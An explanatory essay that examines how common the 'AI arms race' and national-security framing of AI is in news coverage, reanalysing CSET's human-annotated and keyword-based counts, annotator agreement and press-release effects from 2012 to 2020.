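# The arms-race and national-security framing of AI, and how common it is

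## What it means to call AI an arms race or a security matter

Politicians, executives and journalists use the phrase "AI arms race" for the rivalry between states, above all the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence. The phrase was rare before 2016. Many of the people who use it also describe AI as a matter of national security. In February 2025, weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the US software company Palantir, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China" and "in an AI arms race". *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) places that remark among the many Cold War comparisons that followed the release.

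"Arms race", "race" and "national security" are different claims about AI, so a reader can learn little about how common the others are from a count of one.

### Frames

Researchers who study arms-race and security language about AI mostly treat it as a frame, a concept from communication research. According to *Framing* (Entman, 1993), a writer frames a subject by selecting some aspects of it and making them more noticeable or memorable, so as to promote a particular reading. A writer using a complete frame defines a problem, names a cause, makes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy, though many texts contain only some of these. Entman's example was the "cold war" frame in American foreign news. Journalists who used it presented certain foreign events, such as civil wars, as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression, and recommended American support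 for the other side.

A writer's omissions matter as much as what the writer includes. Entman drew on an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. Seventy-two percent chose a programme that would save 200 for certain over a gamble. When the experimenters described the same programme as one under which 400 people would die, 22 percent chose it.

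AI news works the same way. On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released a plan for AI up to 2030, and it is long enough to support almost any story. Here are two invented openings, both faithful to the text in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017):

- China intends to lead the world in artificial intelligence by 2030 and to use it to strengthen national defence, because it sees the technology as a new focus of international competition.
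- China intends to use artificial intelligence to improve medical care, pensions and the courts as its population ages, though officials expect it to disrupt employment and threaten privacy.

Neither the rivalry version nor the hospital version of the story is false. Readers of the rivalry version learn that a competitor is pulling ahead because of Beijing's ambition, and they can infer the remedy, which is to spend more and share less. Readers of the hospital version will probably wonder whether the hospitals will improve. The Express Tribune used the rivalry framing in its headline, *China aims to become world leader in AI, challenges US dominance*. In the plan's opening section, the State Council referred to "the world's major developed countries" and did not name the United States. It also conceded that China lagged those countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips,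 which fits neither version very well.

### Arms race, competition, national security

In the strict sense, an arms race occurs when rival states raise their military spending or forces unusually fast in response to each other. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, lists the usual examples. Britain and its European competitors built warships against each other from the late 19th century, the US and UK armed late in the 1930s as Germany did, and the nuclear powers built up weapons and delivery systems in the 1950s and 1960s. One side built weapons, the others matched it, and anyone could see who was ahead by counting ships or missiles.

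Lewis thinks AI fails this test on nearly every point, because it is software rather than a weapon, dozens of private firms build it for profit, and nobody agrees on which statistics show who leads. His objection seems right against the claim that AI development as a whole is an arms race, but weaker against the narrower claim that states are racing to put AI into their armed forces. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that AI is more like electricity than a battleship, and that many separate arms races will follow instead of one face-off between two powers. Whether any of these races has begun depends on states' budgets, and on whether one state changes its budget in response to another's.

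The competition frame is much wider. For a count of news articles, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) defined it as language that describes AI development as a race between two or more actors. The actors can be governments or companies, and the terms need not be military. The categories include military competition ("arms race"), historical parallels ("Sputnik Moment"), territory ("supremacy in Europe"), resources ("battle for talent") and a catch-all for other terms, such as "AI rivalry". Under this definition, even a description of two firms bidding for the same engineers counts, so a high figure for the competition frame is poor evidence that journalists see an arms race.

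National-security framing presents AI as bearing on the safety or survival of the state, and it doesn't require a race. An official who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon is talking about national security without mentioning a competitor. In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks treat "AI race" and "AI competition" as milder terms, while "AI arms race" and "AI cold war" cast the other state as a threat grave enough to call for exceptional measures, and "cold war" adds military imagery. This distinction is a useful rule of thumb, but it is probably too simple for counting how often people use the security framing, since a speaker can make the full security claim without either phrase.

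### Security as a claim to special powers

Scholars call the process by which an issue becomes a security matter securitisation. According to the theory, developed by the international-relations scholars Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, when a person in authority calls something a security matter, they perform an act, as they would by making a promise. Wæver argues in *Securitization and Desecuritization* that a representative of the state who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means will block it. The speaker claims that something, usually the state, faces a threat to its survival, and an audience accepts or rejects the exceptional measures proposed. If the audience accepts them, the issue is no longer subject to the bargaining and trade-offs of ordinary politics. Wæver was wary of this because people in power can use the label to take control of an issue.

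*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) cautions that a successful attempt to portray something as a security threat shows that people were persuaded, but leaves open whether the danger is real. It also gives an example of an exceptional measure. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that would match people across most kinds of mental work.

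Security language about AI comes in two nearly opposite kinds, which differ in what the speaker takes the danger to be. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press. In some, the danger is a rival state. The report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, set up to advise the president and Congress, contains 696 references to China. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* presents the United States as defending the "free world" against rivals, chiefly China. In other texts, the danger is AI itself, and humanity is what needs protecting. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for an international system of governance. In securitisation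 theory, security claims on this scale are called macrosecuritisation.

People who fear China tend to want American AI to move faster, while people who fear AI itself tend to want everyone to move more carefully, which requires China's agreement. Some policies address both fears. For example, a rule that companies must guard the weights of their best models (the learned numbers that make a model work) keeps those weights from both Beijing and criminals. But the two concerns can also conflict. Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* recounts how allies of the US technology industry criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on the "existential threat" of AI alongside two Chinese scholars.

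The words "threat", "security" and "existential" occur in both kinds, so counting them does not tell the two apart. Only the kind in which the state is at risk is national-security framing as defined above. The 25 texts cannot show how common either kind is, because Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells picked influential sources and, for the government reports, looked for documents that already treated AI as a security or risk issue.

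### From a warning to a headline, 2015 to 2018

The phrase reached a wide public as a warning. On 28 July 2015, at the opening of an AI research conference, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, released its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). The signatories, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, called for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets beyond meaningful human control, and wrote that "starting a military AI arms race is a bad idea". CBS News' *Hawking, Musk* put that sentence in its headline. The signatories were using "arms race" in something close to its strict sense, in which major military powers build weapons against one another.

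On 30 November 2016 Senator Ted Cruz chaired what his office billed as the first congressional hearing solely on AI. His opening remarks, which his office published in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, were mostly about medicine, transport and economic growth. Near the end he said that ceding leadership in AI to "China, Russia and other foreign governments" could have implications for national security, but he did not use the terms "arms race" or "cold war" anywhere in the remarks.

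China's plan followed in July 2017. It aimed for China to match the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. On 1 September, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren in a televised lesson that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". According to the Associated Press, in *Putin* (2017), he also called it strongly undesirable for anyone to win a monopoly, and Gant News quoted him promising to share Russian AI with other countries as Russia does its nuclear technology. The line about ruling the world spread furthest, and Meyer (2017) used it in the title of *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), in the Texas National Security Review, credited Putin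 with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. In Entman's terms, coverage had selected one line from a short speech and made it salient.

Arms-race headlines about superpowers date from the same period. *Wired* ran one in 2017, the *Wall Street Journal* ran "The New Arms Race in AI" in March 2018, and that November Bloomberg wrote that China was winning. The related phrase "AI cold war" goes back to a *Wired* article of October 2018, according to He and Heeks.

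### Counting it

In November 2018, *Foreign Affairs* published *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a critical review essay by the AI policy researchers Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding. It reported that "AI arms race" had fewer than 300 Google results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by the time of writing. It also reported that LexisNexis, a database of news and legal texts, was gaining an article on the subject almost every week.

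The phrase surely spread, since noise is unlikely to account for a rise of more than 150-fold, but the figure is nearly useless as a measure of how common the framing is. Google's totals are rough estimates and include copies, such as a Pakistani exam-preparation site's repost of the whole *Foreign Affairs* essay. Searches also count works that argue against arms-race thinking, including the essay itself and the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), just as they count Sankar. Some hits have nothing to do with states. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) is about machine-written submissions swamping magazines and the attempts to detect them. The LexisNexis rate of one article a week comes to about fifty a year, a modest number for an idea that the essay calls ubiquitous.

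A more serious problem is that a raw count ignores how much was written about AI overall. Writing about AI of every sort increased greatly in those years, so almost any phrase connected with it would have become more frequent. Prevalence, the share of texts mentioning AI that use the frame, shows how people typically describe AI. For example, a newspaper might have run 100 articles mentioning AI in 2015, 20 of which used the competition frame, and 1,000 in 2019, 80 of which used it. The count would have quadrupled while the share fell from 20 percent to 8. CSET's researchers found a similar pattern in real articles, with a growing number using the frame but a share that had peaked in 2015.

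Somebody still has to decide which 80 articles use the frame. A keyword search does it by rule, counting an article whenever a listed phrase appears near a mention of AI. It is cheap, other researchers can repeat it exactly, and it can cover millions of texts. Suppose that in the invented newspaper it returns 50 articles for 2019, of which 10 are about essay detectors and the like. The search then gives a prevalence of 5 percent where the truth is 8, and it has missed half of the real cases. Each miss is a false negative, a text that uses the frame but that the method does not catch. Real statements show how far the phrase and the ideas come apart:

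| Statement | Contains "arms race" | Competition frame | National-security framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sankar on China, 2025 | yes | yes | yes |
| Cruz's opening remarks, 2016 | no | yes | yes |
| Schneier on Security on detecting AI text, 2026 | yes | no | no |
| Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, 2023 | no | no | no, the danger is to humanity |

A keyword search can get the trend in this framing wrong because vocabulary changes. A word list built around "arms race" in 2015 would have missed "AI cold war" three years later, and the change in wording would have looked like a decline in the framing. If the search missed the same fraction every year, the trend would be about right even though the level was wrong.

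Human annotation, in which trained readers follow written rules to mark where a frame occurs, deals with most of this. A reader can see what Cruz was claiming even without the phrase. But annotators are slow and disagree with one another, so the corpora (the sets of texts under study) tend to be small. Researchers often compromise by searching first and then reading the results. He and Heeks searched two scholarly databases for "AI cold war", excluded papers on business management and other rivalries, and kept 62 publications. This method removes false hits but can't recover relevant texts that the search missed.

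Entman also complained that coders tend to count messages as though all were equally prominent, and this applies to machines as well. "Arms race" in a headline then counts the same as "arms race" in the nineteenth paragraph, inside a quotation from someone who dislikes the term.

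## Three outlets, 2012 to 2019

CSET's definition of the competition frame comes from *Mainframes*, an August 2020 study by Andrew Imbrie, James Dunham, Rebecca Gelles and Catherine Aiken. It has five categories, ranging from "arms race" to "battle for talent". The researchers had noticed the arms-race headlines of 2017 and 2018 and asked how accurately they represented elite opinion about AI. They reasoned that the wording of the news is a rough indicator of whether attitudes are becoming more competitive, because leaders use language to justify new investments and public perceptions in turn affect leaders' decisions.

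They wrote that the arms-race narrative "obscures more than it reveals", and they worried that governments that believed in a race would neglect safety. Their employer, CSET, also took part in the debate. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists it among the bodies that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China.

They drew on English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in three outlets: the global news agency Reuters, the American military-affairs site Defense One, and the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. More than 4,000 of these articles discussed AI.

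### How readers decided

CSET's analysts used examples of the frame from a small set of articles to write an annotation guide. They tested it with annotators at a contractor, SPi Global, and revised it several times. They then sent the contractor about 19,000 documents, including a 10,000-article sample from LexisNexis that is excluded from the three-outlet results. Annotators decided whether each document discussed AI, even as a side topic, and if so, whether it contained the frame. When it did, they marked the paragraphs and exact words where the frame appeared.

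Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021), in *RheFrameDetect*, describe this procedure and give some of the examples behind it. The language must concern AI and at least imply that one actor is gaining on another. A phrase about great-power "rivalry focusing on technological supremacy" counts, as does a sentence saying that the Chinese company iFlyTek "often beats" Facebook, DeepMind and IBM's Watson in speech-processing competitions. "Trade war" does not count when the subject is trade. Nor does a description of a company as "under fire" and "besieged" by an American campaign, because those words describe what one side is doing and imply no relative advantage.

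The examples do not always follow the rule. Ghosh and Loustaunau accept a sentence about China "outpacing" other countries in 5G, a standard for mobile networks, because outpacing entails a race. But the sentence doesn't mention AI, and they reject "trade war" for that same reason. Perhaps the rest of the 5G article was about AI, but that could be true of the trade-war article too.

They also print five paragraphs in which annotators marked the frame:

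- The television host Jim Cramer puts Amazon "ahead of everybody else" in AI.
- Carmakers compete for engineers in Silicon Valley.
- A web developer called Enterprise Monkey is growing its "leadership" in AI.
- Amazon, Microsoft and IBM fight the "biggest battle on the internet" over video services.
- A robot climbs out of a car faster than the other robots "in the competition".

None of the five is about a rivalry between states. Ghosh and Loustaunau chose them to demonstrate their software, so the examples may not be typical, but they show how broad the rule is.

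The robot paragraph is the strangest because it describes a literal competition. It closely matches the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which the Pentagon's research agency held in June 2015. DARPA's *Robots Elicit Cheers, Gasps and Groans* (2015) describes nearly two dozen robots attempting tasks in simulated disaster zones. The winner, a South Korean robot, got out of its modified vehicle faster than its rivals, according to Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*. An annotator who marked "competition" in this paragraph was applying the guide literally to a report on a robot contest.

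### What people used the frame for

The CSET researchers also sorted uses of the frame by purpose. Motivation means trying to change the status quo, for example by getting Congress to spend more. Explanation means describing the state of the world, and critique means attacking the frame itself.

Critique and motivation can be hard to tell apart. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then an under secretary of defense, said there might be an AI arms race but "we're not yet in it", a remark that CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) quotes. Motivation is the better label, because Griffin was calling for the United States to invest more in AI, but an annotator without that context could take the remark for critique. The agreement figures that Ghosh and Loustaunau report are for whether and where the frame occurs, and the purpose labels are probably less reliable.

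Explanation was by far the most common purpose, as one would expect from a corpus made up mostly of agency news. An increasing share of articles used the frame for motivation or critique. Both purposes were more common in Defense One, which runs opinion and analysis alongside news, than in Reuters, so the increase is difficult to interpret. If Defense One supplied a larger share of the articles in later years, motivation and critique would have risen even if no journalist or official had changed how they talked.

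Motivational use was most often associated with people from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department in the United States, and with the French and Russian governments abroad. Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark about ruling the world probably accounts for much of the association with Russia. The Chinese government was not near the top of the list, although Americans who use the frame usually have China in mind. Its absence may reflect whom English-language reporters quote more than how Beijing talks.

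All of these are counts, not rates. Senators may rank high because Reuters quotes them often, and Pentagon officials because Defense One covers the Pentagon. The counts show whose race talk reached readers, but not whether a senator was more likely to talk this way than a university president.

The companies most often associated with the frame were American, Japanese, Finnish, Indian and Chinese. Finland is an odd entry on a list about AI, and is most likely there because of Nokia, which makes 5G equipment. If so, the loose treatment of 5G affected the results as well as the guide.

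### Seven articles in a hundred

The counts that Ghosh and Loustaunau print allow a check on how common the frame was in each outlet.

| Outlet | Articles discussing AI | With the competition frame | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 3,496 | 249 | 7.1% |
| Defense One | 537 | 43 | 8.0% |
| *Foreign Affairs* | 55 | 1 | 1.8% |
| All three | 4,088 | 293 | 7.2% |

About 7 percent of the articles that discussed AI described it as a contest, under a rule loose enough to include robot races and carmakers hiring engineers. The share that described an arms race in the strict sense must be smaller, and is probably much smaller.

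The 7 percent figure also depends on which documents are counted. CSET's researchers excluded 4,883 documents that their initial search had found in the three outlets, because annotators judged that they did not discuss AI. With those documents included, the same 293 articles would make up about 3 percent of the total.

Reuters published about 85 percent of all the articles and about 85 percent of those that used the framing, so any trend in the pooled figures is nearly a Reuters trend. Defense One published 43 articles that used the framing, compared with the 38 expected at Reuters' rate. That difference is too small to mean much, although one might expect far more race talk from an outlet whose readers are soldiers, officials and contractors.

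The 1.8 percent figure for *Foreign Affairs* is not evidence that its writers avoided the frame. At a rate of 7 percent, about four of its 55 articles would have had the frame, and chance alone would leave one or none roughly one time in ten. Fifty-five articles also seems low for eight years of a foreign-policy journal when a passing mention of AI was enough to qualify. Annotators marked only one of the 30 paragraphs in the one framed article. That article could hardly be the journal's 2018 essay *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, which is about the frame from the title onwards, so either the essay was not in the sample or the annotators missed the frame in it.

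### How far the readers agreed

Two annotators independently read 10 percent of the documents and agreed on 97 percent of them. That sounds nearly perfect, but the frame is so rare that two people who paid no attention to the text would also agree most of the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the readers achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

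Suppose each annotator marks 7 percent of articles at random. Both will say yes to 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.5 percent of them, and both will say no to 0.93 × 0.93, or about 86.5 percent. Chance agreement is about 87 percent and observed agreement is 97 percent, so kappa is (0.97 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.77. Researchers who code texts often want 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions and accept about 0.67 for tentative ones, so 0.77 is decent but not outstanding.

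The calculation depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the published figures. It assumes that the 97 percent agreement is for the frame alone, and only in articles that discuss AI. If the figure also covers documents that don't mention AI, where the answer is automatically no, the frame's rate falls to about 5 percent and kappa to 0.68. The calculation also assumes that the two annotators marked the frame about equally often, but dropping this assumption hardly changes kappa. Rounding matters a little more, since true agreement between 96.5 and 97.5 percent gives a kappa from 0.73 to 0.81.

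If two annotators each mark 70 of 1,000 articles as framed this way and agree on 97 percent of the articles, they differ on 30. Both mark the same 55, and each marks 15 that the other doesn't. The prevalence is 5.5 percent if both must agree and 8.5 percent if one is enough. That range is a fair margin of error for the 7 percent, and it would matter a great deal when comparing one year with the next.

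Agreement on paragraphs was 87 percent. Annotators marked about 7 percent of the paragraphs they judged, so chance agreement is also 87 percent and kappa is roughly 0.01. That would mean the annotators did no better than random at finding the paragraph that contained the frame. This is hard to believe, partly because software learned to predict the paragraph labels rather well, which it could not have done with random ones. Ghosh and Loustaunau probably calculated the 87 percent in some other way, perhaps only over paragraphs that at least one annotator had marked. They don't explain the figure, so it isn't reliable.

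### Whether software could do the reading

Ghosh and Loustaunau, working under contract to CSET, built RheFrameDetect to replace the annotators and monitor the news in near real time. The software follows the same sequence as the annotators. A keyword search finds articles that mention AI. The software then converts each article into several hundred numbers that represent its wording, and a classifier trained on the annotators' labels identifies the articles that use the framing. A second classifier does the same for paragraphs, and the last step looks for the exact words that express the framing.

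A program that answered "no" every time would classify 93 percent of the articles correctly, so overall accuracy is not a useful measure. The measures that matter are recall, the fraction of articles with the framing that the software finds, and precision, the fraction of the articles it flags that actually have the framing.

The software did badly on whole articles. One of the two best all-round classifiers found 25 percent of framed articles, and half of the articles it flagged were framed. The classifier with the highest recall found 67 percent of framed articles, but only 17 percent of those it flagged were framed. Annotators found the frame in 6.7 percent of all 14,072 articles that discussed AI, including the LexisNexis sample. At these rates, the first classifier would have put the figure at about 3 percent and the second at about 26 percent.

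The software did much better on paragraphs, but it faced a far easier problem, because the annotators had labelled paragraphs only in articles where they had already found the frame. The best classifier, trained on the exact words that annotators had highlighted, found 87 percent of the framed paragraphs, with a precision of 76 percent. If the first of those article classifiers had screened the articles, it would have missed three quarters of the framed ones, and the whole system would have caught perhaps a fifth of the framed paragraphs. So the CSET findings depend on human readers, and in 2021 this software could not have extended them to later years.

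Language models have since become the obvious replacement, but the evidence on them is mixed. *Beyond the Battlefield* (2025) reports a test of Mistral-7b, a small open model, which labelled 32,000 articles with 15 general frames, such as "security and defense" and "economic". Across the frames, its precision averaged 39 percent and its recall 58 percent. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2026), Gu, Li and colleagues studied a different task, labelling events, and concluded that the models help human annotators but do poorly on their own. Mistral-7b is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which would likely be better at spotting the competition frame.

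### The peak in 2015

CSET's most interesting finding is the 2015 peak in the frame's share of AI articles.

Journalists wrote much less about AI in 2015 than in 2019, so the 2015 peak may rest on few articles. Suppose the corpus has 200 articles about AI from 2015. At the overall rate, 14 of them would contain the frame. If 20 did, the share would be 10 percent, and the year would look like a peak. Chance alone would produce 20 or more about 7 percent of the time in a single year of that size, and at least once in eight such years more than 40 percent of the time.

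*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) searched a much larger set of US news and also found that the competition share peaked in 2015, so the peak is probably not just noise.

The cause of the peak in the competition frame's share is unclear, but the peak came too early to be explained by the race between superpowers. China's AI plan, Putin's remark and the first of the headlines that prompted the study all date from 2017, when the share was already below its peak. If the frame mainly tracked rivalry between Washington and Beijing, one would expect its share to have risen in 2017 and 2018.

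In 2015, the signatories of an open letter on autonomous weapons asked whether humanity would start "a global AI arms race" or prevent one, as CNAS notes. Any article that quoted the question would count towards the frame. The DARPA finals also took place that year, and the guide let annotators count at least one report of a robot contest. That report may have come from the LexisNexis sample rather than the three outlets, but Reuters and Defense One had good reason to cover the event too. With numbers this small, a couple of dozen stories about the letter and the finals could make the difference.

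### Whether coverage matured

The CSET researchers took the falling share as a sign that reporting on AI had become "more sophisticated and diverse". A year later, in *Contending Frames*, Imbrie and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the decline "may indicate" this.

Another explanation fits equally well. As AI spread into ordinary products, more articles mentioned it in passing, and these rarely frame it in any way. Suppose that in 2015 an agency ran 100 articles mainly about AI, 10 of them with the frame, and 50 that only mentioned it. The share with the frame would be 10 in 150, or 6.7 percent. If in 2019 it ran 300 articles mainly about AI, 30 with the frame, and 600 that only mentioned it, the share would halve to 3.3 percent, even though 10 percent of the articles mainly about AI used the frame in both years.

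There is some evidence for this kind of dilution. Imbrie and colleagues later read a sample of unframed articles from the wider US news and found that many were advertisements for products with AI in them or stories that mentioned AI only briefly. Reuters presumably carries fewer advertisements than the press-release services in that corpus, but it does carry a lot of company news.

The change in purposes only partly supports the maturity reading. The rise in critique fits it, since writers who question a frame have presumably thought about it. But the rise in motivation means that people were increasingly citing the race as a reason to act, which is what worried the CSET researchers.

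Imbrie and colleagues contrasted the three outlets, which they described as serving niche foreign-policy audiences, with the general press. That description seems wrong for a corpus that is mostly Reuters, whose stories run in general newspapers around the world. The two outlets that fit it, Defense One and *Foreign Affairs*, had 44 framed articles between them in eight years, or five to six a year, too few to establish a trend among foreign-policy readers. A fairer test of whether coverage matured would divide the number of framed articles by the number mainly about AI, separately for each outlet, and check what the remaining articles covered.

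## A wider search of US news, 2012 to 2020

Most of the articles in CSET's first count came from a single news agency. For *Contending Frames*, published in May 2021, Imbrie and colleagues collected a far larger set of American news articles, used a keyword search instead of human readers, and compared the competition frame with three other ways of writing about AI. The competition frame was the most common of the four, but it appeared in only about 1.4 percent of the articles that mentioned AI. Human readers had found it in about 7 percent of such articles from the three outlets in the first count.

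### From 7.9 million articles to 1,702

The articles came from Metabase, a commercial LexisNexis feed that the company says carries 3 to 5 million news articles and social media posts a day. Imbrie and colleagues kept only English-language articles from US national, newswire and trade sources in the feed's top two ranks. That left 7.9 million articles from 325 sources, and 125,567 of those articles contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

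They searched these for four frames:

- Competition: the frame that CSET's readers had looked for in the three outlets.
- Killer robots: weapons will choose and attack targets without human supervision, and many who use the frame want a ban.
- World without work: AI will replace human workers instead of helping them.
- Economic gold rush: AI will raise productivity and create enormous wealth.

An article counted towards the competition frame if a mention of AI appeared within 20 characters of a listed term. The terms included various forms of "Sputnik", "foreign adversary", "arms race", "battle", "competition", "conflict", "rivalry", "superiority" and "strategic advantage". Twenty characters is three or four words, so small changes in wording can affect whether a phrase counts. For example, "an arms race with China over artificial intelligence" counts because 17 characters separate the two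 terms, but adding "and Russia" after "China" widens the gap to 28, and the phrase no longer counts.

The rule for the other three frames was mostly looser. An article that mentioned AI counted if it also contained a phrase such as "killer robots", "mass joblessness" or "golden opportunity", apparently anywhere in the text. Only a few ordinary words had to appear near another word, such as "ban" near AI or "replace" near "job". The short window for the competition frame lowered its count, while everyday words like "battle" and "competition" raised it. It's hard to say which effect was larger, so the ranking of the four frames is less certain than it appears from the counts.

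| Frame | Articles, 2012–2020 | Articles in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year of highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

The totals add up to 3,540, but only 3,207 articles contained any of the four frames, because an article with two frames counted once for each. Those 3,207 are 2.6 percent of the articles that mentioned AI.

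If the 728 articles in the 2020 column were 1.3 percent of that year's total, about 56,000 articles mentioned AI in 2020, or 45 percent of the nine-year set. Any average over the period therefore depends heavily on 2020.

### Hits that aren't the frame

An article about a company that "uses AI to battle cancer" passes the competition test, and so does one about a student who wins "an AI competition". Imbrie and colleagues left "terminator" off the killer-robots list because it brought in too many articles on other subjects, but they kept "winners and losers" as a sign of the world-without-work frame. Seeking Alpha, a website for stock-market investors, published 107 of the 688 articles under that frame, more than any other source. Its writers probably used the phrase to refer to shares more often than workers.

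Word searches also ignore negation. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two sentences that differ only in the word "not", one supporting AI in education and one opposing it. The competition count therefore includes writers who deny that there is an arms race, though CSET's human readers also counted them.

Imbrie and colleagues report a check on the articles that the search didn't flag but no check on the ones it did, so the number of false hits among the 1,702 is unknown.

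### Six misses in 250

For that check, they read 250 articles and found "only six" that used one of the four frames without the search having caught it. Six sounds like a good result, but the frames are so rare that it isn't. If the 250 were a random sample of the articles without a flagged frame, the arithmetic is:

- articles without a flagged frame: 125,567 − 3,207 = 122,360
- rate of misses: 6 / 250 = 2.4 percent
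- implied misses: 122,360 × 0.024 ≈ 2,940

Even if all 3,207 hits used the framing, the search would then have found only 52 percent of the roughly 6,150 framed articles.

The estimate is rough because it multiplies a count of only six by several hundred. The usual 95 percent interval for 6 in 250 is 1.1 to 5.1 percent, which gives about 1,350 to 6,300 missed articles. Recall could be between 34 and 70 percent. The share of AI articles with at least one of the four frames would be between 3.6 and 7.6 percent, with a best guess of 4.9 percent, compared with the 2.6 percent that the search found.

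The correction affects one of the main findings, that more than 95 percent of articles do not use these four frames "or any identifiable frame". The best guess, that 4.9 percent of articles use at least one of the four, is barely consistent with that finding, and the top of the range is not. The claim about "any identifiable frame" is weaker still. Besides advertisements and passing mentions of AI, Imbrie and colleagues found articles among the 250 that used other frames, including worries about surveillance and about biased training data. So the 95 percent describes articles without the four frames, and many of them may well frame AI in some other way.

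The six misses could belong to any of the four frames. If they split in the same proportions as the hits, the competition frame's true share would be about 2.5 percent. If all six were competition articles, its share would be 3.7 percent, or 6.4 percent at the top of the range.

### Readers found five times as many

A second comparison suggests that the search missed far more. CSET's human readers had also labelled 10,000 LexisNexis articles from 2012 to 2019. According to Ghosh and Loustaunau's counts, the readers judged that 9,984 of these discussed AI and found the competition frame in 649, or 6.5 percent. That is close to the 7.2 percent for the three outlets and almost five times the rate from the keyword search. If 6.5 percent held for all 125,567 articles, more than 8,000 would contain the frame, and the search would have found about a fifth of them.

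Part of the gap must come from the word list and the short window. A search using the terms that CSET names would have missed all five paragraphs that Ghosh and Loustaunau print as examples of the frame. Two don't mention AI. Two describe a company as "ahead" or as a leader, which are not among the named terms. The last contains "battle", but 42 characters after "Artificial Intelligence", which is outside the window. The articles might have matched elsewhere, and CSET's full list is longer than the terms it names, but missing all five suggests that the search undercounts the frame.

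People are also bad at writing word lists. In *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, King, Lam and Roberts asked 43 people, mostly politics students, to list words for finding Twitter posts about Obamacare. They listed 149 different words, 66 percent of which appeared on only one list, and no two lists were the same. Almost all were sensible words that the other participants would have recognised. CSET's analysts had an advantage because they built their search after readers had highlighted hundreds of real examples, and recognising a word is much easier than recalling it. Even so, their search rule misses the phrase "ahead of everybody else".

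The contractor's annotators applied the competition frame very broadly, and the check on 250 articles gives some evidence that this matters. If their 6.5 percent rate applied to the same corpus, about 13 of the 250 unflagged articles should have contained the competition frame, but CSET's researchers found only six with any of the four frames. A number that low would occur by chance only about one time in fifty, so CSET's researchers were probably applying a stricter standard than the annotators, or else the two sets of articles differed.

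The two sets of articles may well have differed. Readers judged that all but 16 of the 10,000 LexisNexis articles discussed AI, whereas they rejected more than half of the Reuters material. Someone had evidently screened the LexisNexis sample first, but Ghosh and Loustaunau don't describe how. A stricter screen would leave a larger share of articles that are mainly about AI, where the frame should turn up more often than in articles that mention AI once. The effect could be large, since about a third of the 3,314 news articles that Kunjar and colleagues collected because they contained the name of the disease mpox were not substantially about it. The different years matter much less, since the keyword rate in 2020 was about the same as before.

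The readers' 6.5 percent is the better figure for articles with any suggestion that somebody is ahead in AI. For explicit contest language, roughly 2 to 4 percent seems reasonable, which is the keyword rate corrected for misses. CSET could have narrowed this uncertainty considerably by running its keyword search on the 9,984 articles that already had labels, but it reports no such test.

### Press releases

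PR Newswire supplied 28 percent of the articles that mentioned AI, far more than any other source. Companies pay it to send their announcements to newsrooms and websites, so publicists usually write the articles. PRWeb and Business Wire offer the same service, and together the three account for about 43 percent of the AI articles in the corpus.

Dividing each outlet's competition articles by its approximate number of AI articles gives a rate.

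| Source | AI articles, roughly | Competition articles | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR Newswire | 35,200 | 380 | 1.1% |
| PRWeb | 12,600 | 99 | 0.8% |
| Morningstar | 10,000 | 111 | 1.1% |
| Forbes | 7,500 | 230 | 3.1% |
| TheStreet.com | 7,500 | 109 | 1.4% |
| Business Wire | 6,300 | 30 | 0.5% |
| *The New York Times* | 3,800 | 105 | 2.8% |

PR Newswire published the most competition articles only because it publishes so much. Its rate is about a third of that at Forbes or the *Times*. The three press-release services supply 30 percent of the competition articles, which makes the frame look more widespread among journalists than it was. Because they supply an even larger share of the total, they also make the frame look rarer, lowering the overall rate from 1.7 to 1.4 percent.

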